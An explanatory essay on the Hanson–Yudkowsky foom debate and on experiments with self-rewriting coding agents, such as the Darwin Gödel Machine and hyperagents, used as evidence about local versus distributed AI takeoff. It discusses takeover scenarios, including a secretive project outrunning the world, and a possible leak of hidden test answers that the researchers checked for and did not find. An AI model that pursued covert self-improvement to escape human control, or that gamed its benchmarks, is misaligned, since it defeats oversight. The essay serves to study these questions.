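# What partly self-modifying AI systems show about the 2008 foom debate

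## The 2008 debate and the systems now offered as evidence

In the AI foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed over what would happen once an artificial intelligence could improve itself. They argued mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI system was likely to improve itself so fast that it would leave every rival, and the rest of the world, behind. Hanson expected improvement to come from many systems and firms that copy, buy and sell each other's advances. In 2008 there was little evidence to test either expectation against. Some AI systems now change part of themselves, and researchers have measured what those changes achieve.

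Hanson opened the main exchange on 12 November 2008 with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools, uses them to make still better ones, keeps the main results to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked readers what would persuade them to give such a plan even a tiny chance. James Miller and Carl Shulman added guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street on 29 June 2011. (The chronology on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky wrote, gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that Wednesday was the 29th.) In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts and the transcript in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

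The same volume reprints a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which recast the dispute as an open problem in economics about how much further improvement an AI gets when it invests its abilities in improving itself. People in the AI industry now ask a version of this question about their own work. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated from end to end. Anthropic is one of the companies that would do the automating. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether the gains stay with one developer or spread to the others.

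### Speed, locality and danger

Yudkowsky defined foom on 1 December 2008, predicting a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around, and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. This definition combines two claims, and Yudkowsky noticed that most people objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Later discussion often adds a third claim, that the result would be a catastrophe. The three claims need to be assessed separately because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

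Yudkowsky's position on speed was looser than the definition suggests. When Hanson summed it up as an AI growing from unimportant to world-dominating in roughly a week, a rise of more than twenty orders of magnitude, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong for anything but the last stretch. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by rapid growth. A day later he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. He reasoned that a processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, so the whole range is narrow on a machine's scale. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

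Hanson also expected fast growth. Yudkowsky credits him with forecasting that, once machines can do skilled human work, the world economy will double in between a month and a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's retelling of the dispute for general readers on Astral Codex Ten, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Alexander presents Hanson as the gradualist and reports that this role later passed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicted that world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Christiano's prediction is about speed and could come true whether one firm is far ahead or fifty are level, so the later argument, although better known today, settles little about what Hanson had disputed.

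Hanson had disputed locality. The motion at Jane Street concerned whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson's example was Edinburgh, which gained some advantage from its early part in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. In November 2008, he had estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. On these figures, neither man was certain, and Hanson said in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on the possibility that Yudkowsky was right.

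Whether a takeoff is local depends partly on its speed. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example that he did not himself believe: if a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would almost certainly not find it in that time, and the winner would take everything regardless of trade or competition. Very high returns on self-improvement are therefore enough to produce a local takeoff. At lower returns, the outcome depends chiefly on how much of each improvement stays with whoever discovered it. Hanson and Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI systems to share or not to share improvements are central to their disagreement, and current systems provide the most evidence on this point.

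In Yudkowsky's view, whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, so a fast local takeoff could be a disaster or a blessing. He saw hazards in a distributed takeoff too. A newly discovered algorithm can pass from one machine to another but not easily into a human brain, so people might stay poor while a whole economy of AIs raced ahead. A later restatement of the scenario, *Foom & Doom 1*, separates the question of takeoff from the question of danger by giving "foom" and "doom" a post each. An experiment in which an agent gets better at repairing software may bear on whether a takeoff would be local, but it is not evidence about the goals of a far more capable system.

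### How a current AI agent is built

Neither debater described the kind of AI that exists now. Hanson guessed that emulations of scanned human brains would come first. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that programmers would write an AI directly, guided by a few deep insights. Today's systems are built on a base model, a language model that an AI company has trained on a very large body of text and other data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model can have many billions of weights, and programmers write none of them by hand.

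By itself, a base model only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, standing instructions and a record of previous steps. The model responds, perhaps with a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the scaffold ends the loop.

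Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write such an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the language model's parameters (its weights), and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The notation comes from an earlier survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which divides Σ further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The control logic determines, for example, which step comes next and which actions the agent may not take. Both θ and Σ affect what the agent does. The same model can succeed or fail at a task depending on whether its scaffold gives it access to the relevant file, and a good scaffold does little for a model that cannot program.

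The survey also draws a line between the pair and the agent's passing state, such as its working notes on the job in hand. An agent that learns halfway through a task that a certain test always fails has adapted, but it normally loses the lesson when the task ends. Self-improvement in the survey's sense requires a change to θ or Σ that lasts beyond the task and that comes out of the agent's own activity. There are accordingly two basic ways to do it:

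Scaffold rewriting: (θ, Σₜ) → (θ, Σₜ₊₁)

Self-training: (θₜ, Σ) → (θₜ₊₁, Σ)

The subscript t counts rounds of improvement. In scaffold rewriting, the agent edits the software around the model but not the model's weights. In self-training, a training procedure updates the weights using data, tasks or feedback that the model produced, while the scaffold stays fixed. Both are partial self-modification because the system changes only some of what determines its behaviour, and the rest stays fixed or comes from outside. A system could in principle alternate between the two.

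The coding-agent experiments of Ren and colleagues include a small example of a scaffold edit. Their agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its scaffold was a repository of source code that the agent could read and change. In one round, the agent wrote several variants of itself. One variant could now read the complete output of a command. Another could now read the exit status, a number that shows whether a program ended normally or with an error. The agent then built a successor with both features, and in a local check this successor returned all 100,000 lines of a long output together with exit code 7. These are modest conveniences for a programmer, but an agent looking for one error message deep in a test log may depend on them. The DeepSeek model wrote the new code and would also use it, but the model itself had not changed. The same is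 true of other agents of this type, including the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In self-training, a model might set itself a practice question, such as how many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5. It attempts the question twenty times. A short program counts the cases and gets 114, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the lines of reasoning that ended in 114 more probable. After many thousands of such questions, the model may reason better about numbers in general, even with the same prompts and tools. As Ren and colleagues point out in their survey, the agent contributes indirectly, by supplying the material that a separate optimisation procedure uses to make the change. Such updates are slow and expensive, but they affect the model's behaviour everywhere. Scaffold edits are faster, easier to undo and more specific to their setting.

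### The distance from the 2008 picture

The AI in the 2008 argument edits the source code that does its thinking. Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008 gives the example of an AI asked to design a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Unlike other programmers, the AI runs on such an algorithm itself, so it can install a better one when it finds it and work on the next problem with an improved mind.

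The example drew on the idea of a protected level, from a June 2008 post by Yudkowsky. He wrote that humans have improved their tools, their sciences and even their methods of reasoning, but have not changed the brain that does this work. Natural selection likewise produced ever more complicated animals while hardly changing itself. He expected a break with the past only from an AI that could change every part of itself that did the optimising. If the next great invention improved the protected level only slightly, for example through a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he found it quite plausible that the economy would double every seven years or so, but he would not have called that a foom.

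By this standard, an agent that rewrites its scaffold resembles a scientist who buys better instruments, because the model produces every edit but the edits cannot change the model. Self-training comes closer because it does change the model. But people still design the network, the training procedure and the hardware, and the model does not revise itself by understanding its own workings, as Yudkowsky's AI would. So when one of these systems improves for a while and then stalls, that is not strong evidence against his view. He had predicted that self-improvement would usually either die out or explode, and compared it to a nuclear reaction, whose course depends on the feedback factor k, the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the analogy, k is the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. The process fades if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1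 or more.

Yudkowsky already had an example of self-improvement that faded. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding rules. Yudkowsky said it made some useful changes, used them to make a few more, and then stalled. In their survey, Ren and colleagues also cite a criticism Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and weeded out unproductive rules by hand. So a partly self-modifying system that relied on outside help was already known when the debate began.

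Current systems do have some bearing on the dispute. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 against definitions of self-improvement so strict that they exclude what matters in practice, and he was willing to count an AI that writes its own successor or earns the money to rent more computers. Locality can also be studied before any system completes the self-improvement loop, because a scaffold is a set of files that anyone can copy. If an edit that one agent discovers also helps agents built on other companies' models, then improvements can spread between projects, as Hanson supposed. If it helps only the model that found it, each project must make its own progress, which is closer to what Yudkowsky supposed. An agent that relies on another developer's model for every advance is also poorly placed to pull ahead of that developer.

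Four kinds of evidence bear on these points. The debaters' own statements come first because they determine which observations would favour which side. Controlled experiments hold either the model or the scaffold constant, change the other, and measure the effect, in some cases after moving an evolved scaffold to a new model. Observations of AI companies are less controlled, but they cover the places where a takeoff would presumably start. They include how much of the research AI already does there and how soon competitors match an advance. Growth models calculate how a lead widens or shrinks under stated assumptions about the returns on research and about spillover, the part of one developer's improvement that reaches the others.

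## What Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted about sharing between AI systems

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what lets one competitor pull away from the rest. On 16 November 2008, Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best firm and its rivals when several firms are developing the next version of a product. He thought the gap would be wider if quality depended on a few crucial design choices, or if each win brought resources that made the next win easier. It would be narrower if information leaked, if rivals used common standards that let them use the leaks, or if firms bought inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. They disagreed about where AI would fall on these scales.

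### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay where they arose

Yudkowsky set out his case on 3 December 2008 in the post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". It starts from the difference between data and cognitive content, the debaters' term for what a system has learned. The author of a new chess program could get a database of past games. But as far as Yudkowsky could tell, nobody sold what an existing program had learned from such games in a form another program could use, so the new program had to learn it again.

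Yudkowsky explained the difficulty with an apple. Suppose two AIs with identical source code both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Because they do this separately, they end up thinking in effectively different languages. Each can identify the concept the other formed on seeing the apple, and from many such shared reference points they could build a common language, but this takes work even with identical source code. If their architectures differ, it takes so much work that Yudkowsky expected programmers to give a new AI some standard examples and let it do its own learning. That approach makes more sense as computing gets cheaper. In a current language model, the private language would be somewhere in the weights, and a developer cannot simply copy the numbers behind one skill into a model with a different design.

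Yudkowsky made an exception for what he called a code-clade, a family of AIs that share a code base and are designed to trade content. He also doubted that translation problems would delay superintelligences for long. But before that stage, he expected a "hump", a period when growing sophistication makes sharing harder.

Thousands of agents can run on copies of one base model, which makes them close to a code-clade. Yudkowsky made an exception for sharing within a code-clade, so an improvement that passes between these agents does not count against his prediction. Transfer between models that different companies trained separately is a better test of it.

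Yudkowsky also argued that an AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different source code. He allowed that abstract insights would be easier to share, such as a new general algorithm for a subtask that many minds perform, but observed that only a few algorithms in the AI of his day had come into general use. An AI that wanted to adopt another's algorithm would also have to understand what the algorithm was for and how to build it into itself. An AI that understood this much could already do AI theory, the research that goes into designing AIs, and Yudkowsky had said the day before that he expected the real foom to occur when an AI gained this ability. So by the time AIs can trade improvements freely, one of them may already be far ahead of the others.

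This argument from timing is stronger than Yudkowsky's survey of 2008 software because it does not depend on the state of the field that year. But he assumes that the AIs themselves must do the adapting, when human programmers can read about a method and write it into their own systems long before any AI can. His only argument against that route was his observation that few algorithms spread widely.

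A scaffold also differs from the content in the apple example, because it consists of English instructions and ordinary code that any capable language model can read. Experiments that move a scaffold between models therefore bear on his argument about code, but they provide much less evidence about whether learned content can move from one set of weights to another.

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if he were wrong and a community of diverse AIs shared content, code and insights so freely that most of each AI's improvement came from outside it. He thought humans would still fall behind because they couldn't upgrade their brains, and that even brain emulations would struggle to keep up because they would be masses of undocumented code. Hanson replied a few days later that the AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves,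 and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Either man could be right about what would happen to humans whether takeoff is local or distributed, so measurements of sharing between AI systems cannot settle that question.

### Why Hanson expected the sharers to win

Hanson answered on 6 December with "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that a new technology usually appears in many competing forms and then settles into one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail were among the forms that lost. People gradually learn what works, popular designs gain from having many users, and competitors turn to small variations on an accepted standard. Those who keep to an unusual standard tend to be marginalized. Yudkowsky had pointed to the incompatible designs presented at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Hanson thought these were a poor guide because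 technologies vary most when people have only imagined them. He expected commercial developers, who have to make real systems work, to try much harder to be compatible.

Convergence makes sharing possible, and Hanson argued that a project that refused to share would lose because intelligence requires a great deal of content. He thought minds, like cells, ecosystems and developed economies, need an enormous number of good details as well as good structure. He called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy." If he was right, a project starting from scratch without sharing would have to produce alone what an established group accumulates together.

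Hanson's example of such sharing was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had started it after EURISKO, the self-modifying program that stalled. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, and in "I Heart Cyc" (1 December) he predicted that if knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations. Cognitive content would then move between systems with different architectures, which Yudkowsky thought would be very difficult.

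Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had almost no knowledge to export. As a test, he proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge came from the English labels, which meant something only to human readers. Hanson objected that a person would fail the same test, because no one could hold a conversation if all their words turned into random symbols.

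They came closer to agreeing in the comments on "Shared AI Wins", where Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data or data that has already been processed. Hanson said that a baby gets raw data but also inherits a good deal of information through its genes about which patterns to expect, and that parents direct its attention and tell it things. By content he meant anything within an architecture that helps it focus attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky answered that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his AI would start with substantially less built in. Hanson still insisted that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity has learned. Yudkowsky wrote on 11 December that a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, would be enough.

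A base model only partly matches each prediction. It absorbs a vast amount of what people have written, much as Hanson said an AI must. But it learns this from raw text, without importing the processed knowledge of an earlier AI, which is closer to how Yudkowsky expected AIs to learn.

By 7 December, Hanson thought the whole disagreement came down to the power of architecture. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. He argued that modular features are easy to move between systems, so if AIs improve mostly by adding content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a dense series of architectural insights, each powerful enough to help find the next. In his example, twenty insights that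 each double a system's effectiveness multiply it by about a million, which he still considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture consists mostly of deep insights.

Hanson's historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson wrote that Engelbart had the key insights years before anyone else, but that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The case is some evidence against the idea that a head start in self-improving tools is enough. It is weaker evidence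 against Yudkowsky's argument about AI, because better tools did not change the team's brains, and Yudkowsky thought the feedback in the project had been too weak.

Hanson added in 2011 that the speed of silicon and the ability to edit one's own code are real advantages over a biological brain, but that every AI team would have them. These advantages might explain why AIs overtake humans, but cannot explain why one AI overtakes the others.

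### What Yudkowsky allowed and what he ruled out

"Permitted Possibilities and Locality" also contains a list of outcomes that Yudkowsky thought could happen and outcomes that he thought could not. He allowed three:

- Programmers with little insight into intelligence build a mind that is less clever than they are but much faster. It improves itself up to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand how intelligence works, and then shoots up to superintelligence. Yudkowsky regarded this as the main nightmare scenario.
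- Programmers with partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot handle modifying itself, let alone AI theory. The researchers push it along fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. He considered this less likely, and said it would count against him "to some degree".
- Programmers with deep insight build an AI that makes only those changes to itself that it can show to be safe. Its insight speeds it up and the need for precision slows it down.

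Yudkowsky ruled out an improvised self-modifying AI climbing from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping, since he expected the curve to be very steep there. He also ruled out programmers pushing a mostly non-self-modifying AI to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, while progress stayed smooth and the AI still gained no insight into its own workings.

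The last outcome on the forbidden list was Hanson's scenario as summarised by Yudkowsky, who warned that his summary might be a straw man. In it, many specialised AIs, none more competent overall than a human, trade knowledge and skills with one another. The whole economy then grows exponentially, as it does now, but with a much shorter doubling time. Besides pointing to the barriers to trade, Yudkowsky objected to the specialisation. He compared a human skill to the product of an economy with many production lines behind it. An economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs or dishwashers would be very odd, and he thought an AI that could do human-quality biological research and nothing else would be odd for the same reason.

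Both lists include an AI that improves smoothly, but to different levels. Yudkowsky could accept, as an embarrassment, smooth progress driven by researchers up to average human ability. If the same progress continued past the level of a very smart human, it would contradict him. The range between those levels is wide and poorly marked, and a system that is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others is hard to place within it. The condition about insight is also vague, because a model might contribute a great deal to AI research without understanding its own weights.

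Yudkowsky was confident in ruling out smooth outcomes because he thought self-improvement either dies out or explodes, with only a narrow range of conditions in between. Hanson compared this to a bad business plan. A firm surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either very slowly or explosively. It then asks for a million dollars, arguing that even a 0.1% chance of the explosive case would justify the investment. Hanson wrote that investors rightly refuse because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models imply they could. Yudkowsky answered that some companies do grow that way, and that the causes of diminishing returns in human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not plausibly apply to a single mind. Hanson thought the more basic cause was that people take the easiest gains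 first.

### From two scenarios to a set of tests

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2013, asking why the country that knows most doesn't keep getting further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China, for example, was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%. He argued that knowledge crosses borders, so a country that is behind can easily adopt what others have already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled steadily ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. If those genes had spread to other primates, humans would not have pulled far ahead, no matter how strongly one improvement in the brain led to another. On this account, how far improvements spread determines how gains are distributed among competitors, at least over a wide range of growth rates.

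He then described two extreme cases. In an extremely local takeoff, AI designs are so varied that projects trade very little learned content. The few leading projects keep most of their research to themselves, as hedge funds do with their trading methods. One project makes a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has, and its AI begins to sustain its own improvement. This AI can spread over more and more hardware while acting as a single agent. Its abilities rise most steeply near the end, so a rival only seven days behind suddenly faces an enormous technological gap.

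In an extremely global takeoff, progress is distributed across a great many projects. Successful methods have displaced most alternatives, and AIs freely exchange content, code and algorithms. Almost all of any one AI's improvement comes from other AIs or published research, and none could take off alone. Large AIs lack the internal bandwidth to act as one agent, so they split into parts with their own goals. AIs that fall behind catch up easily, and by the time one project has solved 90% of a hard problem, another has solved 88%.

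The incentives to share differ too. In the global case, an AI earns far more by selling a discovery to many others than by using it alone, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy. Yudkowsky noted an extreme exception in a footnote, where the finder of a trick that brings superintelligence within seconds would do better to keep it secret than to sell it.

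Several of these features can be turned into questions about systems that already exist.

| Test | Expected in a local takeoff | Expected in a distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Are improvements portable? | They fail, or need costly rework, in other systems | They work in many systems at little cost |
| Who supplies most of the improvement? | The leading system itself | Other projects, suppliers and published research |
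| How many leading projects are there? | Few | Many |
| Do they publish? | They keep most advances secret | They publish or sell most advances |
| How large are the leads? | Small leads grow into very large ones | Leads stay small because others catch up |

The answers need not all fall in the same column, and Yudkowsky noted that the features might not occur together. An improvement that would work in any system doesn't help rivals while its owner keeps it secret. A few secretive companies might still keep pace with each other by making the same discoveries independently. Experiments on cross-model transfer directly answer only the first question. A positive result shows that an improvement could spread, but doesn't show that it will.

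To answer the second question for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold but runs on a model someone else trained, an experimenter has to compare how much the agent's edits add with how much a newer model adds.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected returns on self-improvement large enough to override the other features. Someone who shares that expectation will give the table less weight. He gave less weight to the variety of AI designs, and on this point he had moved towards Hanson. Progress in computer chess sped up after programmers began to publish the source code of strong programs, because they could build on each other's algorithms. This and Hanson's argument about convergence had shifted him "significantly" towards taking the distributed scenario seriously, although he went only as far as calling it not completely unthinkable. He also thought the balance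 between the two scenarios might be close enough for policy to tip it, so that a well-funded project might get far ahead even in a world that would otherwise have seen a distributed takeoff.

### Why a weak system that stalls fits both views

Most self-improving systems so far have been weak, and both men would expect a weak system to gain a little and then stop. Yudkowsky's example in 2008 was an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine code. It can compile itself into a version that runs perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. He expected any new AI to stall almost at once if it had to improve itself unaided. In his account, programmers keep improving the AI until its own improvements are large enough to lead to others.

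In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to say where that point might lie. The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, had it starting with a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky thought this was much more than necessary. Natural selection has no foresight and cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence. It did so by brute force, searching through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by one rough estimate. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better.

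An AI could fall between evolution and a computer scientist, searching more efficiently than evolution and making many more attempts than the scientist, though with less intelligence. It could also use each improvement to search for the next one, whereas natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations.

Yudkowsky also allowed for a less dramatic possibility, that AIs might be useless at improving AIs until they could do computer science about as well as people. Mice, similarly, would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Human researchers would have to supply the improvements until AIs reached that threshold. His upper limit for the threshold was an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and in many copies. He reasoned that if that AI could not build something better than itself, neither could humans.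 His median estimate fell in the very wide range between an improved compiler and this fast von Neumann.

On this view, each new system that combines more intelligence with more search than any before it is another chance for an explosion to begin. Since no earlier system had started one, Yudkowsky gave the next much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but he gave a much higher chance that some system would over the following decades. One more stalled agent should therefore lower his confidence only slightly.

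Hanson can explain the same stall by what the system did not get from outside. A stall alone therefore does little to decide between his view and Yudkowsky's, as EURISKO shows. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, while Lenat and Hanson thought such programs knew too little. Outside help to only one project does not distinguish the two views either, because Yudkowsky expected programmers to bring an AI to the threshold. Help that reaches many projects at once, such as a better base model that anyone can buy, fits Hanson's account better.

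A stall becomes more informative as the system gets better at AI research. If an AI could do that work as well as the best human researchers, and much faster, but still ran out of improvements, Yudkowsky could no longer say that it was too weak to start. Several systems stalling at the same low level would be harder to interpret. Yudkowsky suggested, with little confidence, that they might all have met a single obstacle that was also hard for evolution, and that progress would be easier beyond it. In that case, the first system to get past the obstacle might improve very quickly, even though every earlier one had stalled.

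## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A local takeoff requires improvements in one system to lead to further improvements in that system. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold allows a small test of this, because it uses the scaffold to do the rewriting. If it gives itself a better file editor, its next change to its own code should be easier. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing an agent that uses its improvements in later edits with one that does not.

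### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that later experiments often use as a baseline. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version tests each change and keeps an archive of earlier agents to build on.

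A run starts with one simple agent. It can run shell commands and can view or overwrite whole files, but its editing tool cannot change a few lines and leave the rest. Each iteration then has six steps:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed.
3. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a programmer.
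4. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code to add the feature. This produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200.
6. The archive stores every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, with a weight for each agent:

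w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of working offspring it has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks starts at about 0.05, so the program rarely picks it but still can.

The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and the agent has to repair the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best agent 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, their scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. Three runs on a 50-task Polyglot subset ended at an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there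 was not due to a lucky run.

The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a single string in it. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. On SWE-bench, it finally scored about the same as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, and lower than the best closed ones. Since the starting agent was deliberately bare, much of the 30-point gain may come from catching up with what human developers already knew.

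The SWE-bench scores could have been inflated, because o1 had access to the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure and could in principle have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that run did not use, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

The system could not change the models' weights, the rule for choosing parents, the diagnosis step or the benchmark. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better at coding will also be better at editing itself. But a higher Polyglot score means that the scaffold helped o3-mini with the exercises, while the next edit depends on how well the same scaffold helps Claude. The Polyglot run is therefore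 a less direct test of self-improvement than the SWE-bench run.

### Whether better agents made better edits

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements accumulated in the agents being edited but not in the editor. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A third, greedy version kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

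| Version | Which agent makes the edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by weighted chance | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | Always the starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most useful comparison for the foom debate is with the fixed editor, which gained 19 points on SWE-bench even though better agents could not lead to better edits. The full system, which had that feedback, gained 30 points, so the feedback may account for the other 11. About 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with about 33% of the fixed editor's, or roughly 41 usable agents against 26 over 80 iterations.

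These figures allow a crude estimate of the feedback factor k. Suppose each of the 19 points gained by direct editing leads to k further points, each of those leads to k more, and so on. The total gain is then 19 / (1 − k), and a total of 30 points puts k at about 0.37. The Polyglot subset gives about 0.42. Both values are well below 1, the level at which improvement would sustain itself. But percentage points are a poor unit for this estimate, because the last tasks on a benchmark are usually the hardest. The estimate also leaves out any feedback that would have appeared after the eightieth iteration.

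Some of the full system's advantage may also come from a larger budget, since its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for the fixed editor. However, the fixed editor's gains tapered off early, which suggests that more money would not have helped it much. The greedy version's agents also edited themselves with their own improvements, yet it scored hardly better than the fixed editor. Self-improvement raised the result only when the search could also return to weaker agents. In the full SWE-bench run, the line of descent leading to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent, so a system that kept only its best version would have abandoned that line.

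### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve. The model o1 proposes changes and the agent carries them out, so a better agent can implement the proposals more skilfully but cannot change how the system arrives at them. The design also depends on the benchmark being about coding, because an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at rewriting its own software as a result.

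In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code and the results of earlier versions. The archive and the random choice of parents remain much as before.

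The team ran the system on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function, the formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot to perform a movement. Over 100 iterations, the median test score of five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 in robotics. When the meta agent was kept in its original form, the final scores were only 0.0 and 0.213.

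The starting agent scored 0.0 in paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the team says that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. An agent that guessed "accept" or "reject" at random in the correct format would score about 0.5, so the rise from there to 0.710 better indicates what the system learned about judging papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a diagnosis step that people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

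To measure whether the improvement procedure itself had improved, the team defined a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. They take a meta agent, freeze it, and let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. Then:

imp@k = (test score of the best new task agent) − (test score of the starting task agent)

The team uses separate validation tasks to pick the best agent. The meta agent is fixed during the measurement, so imp@k reflects only how good it already is at making improvements.

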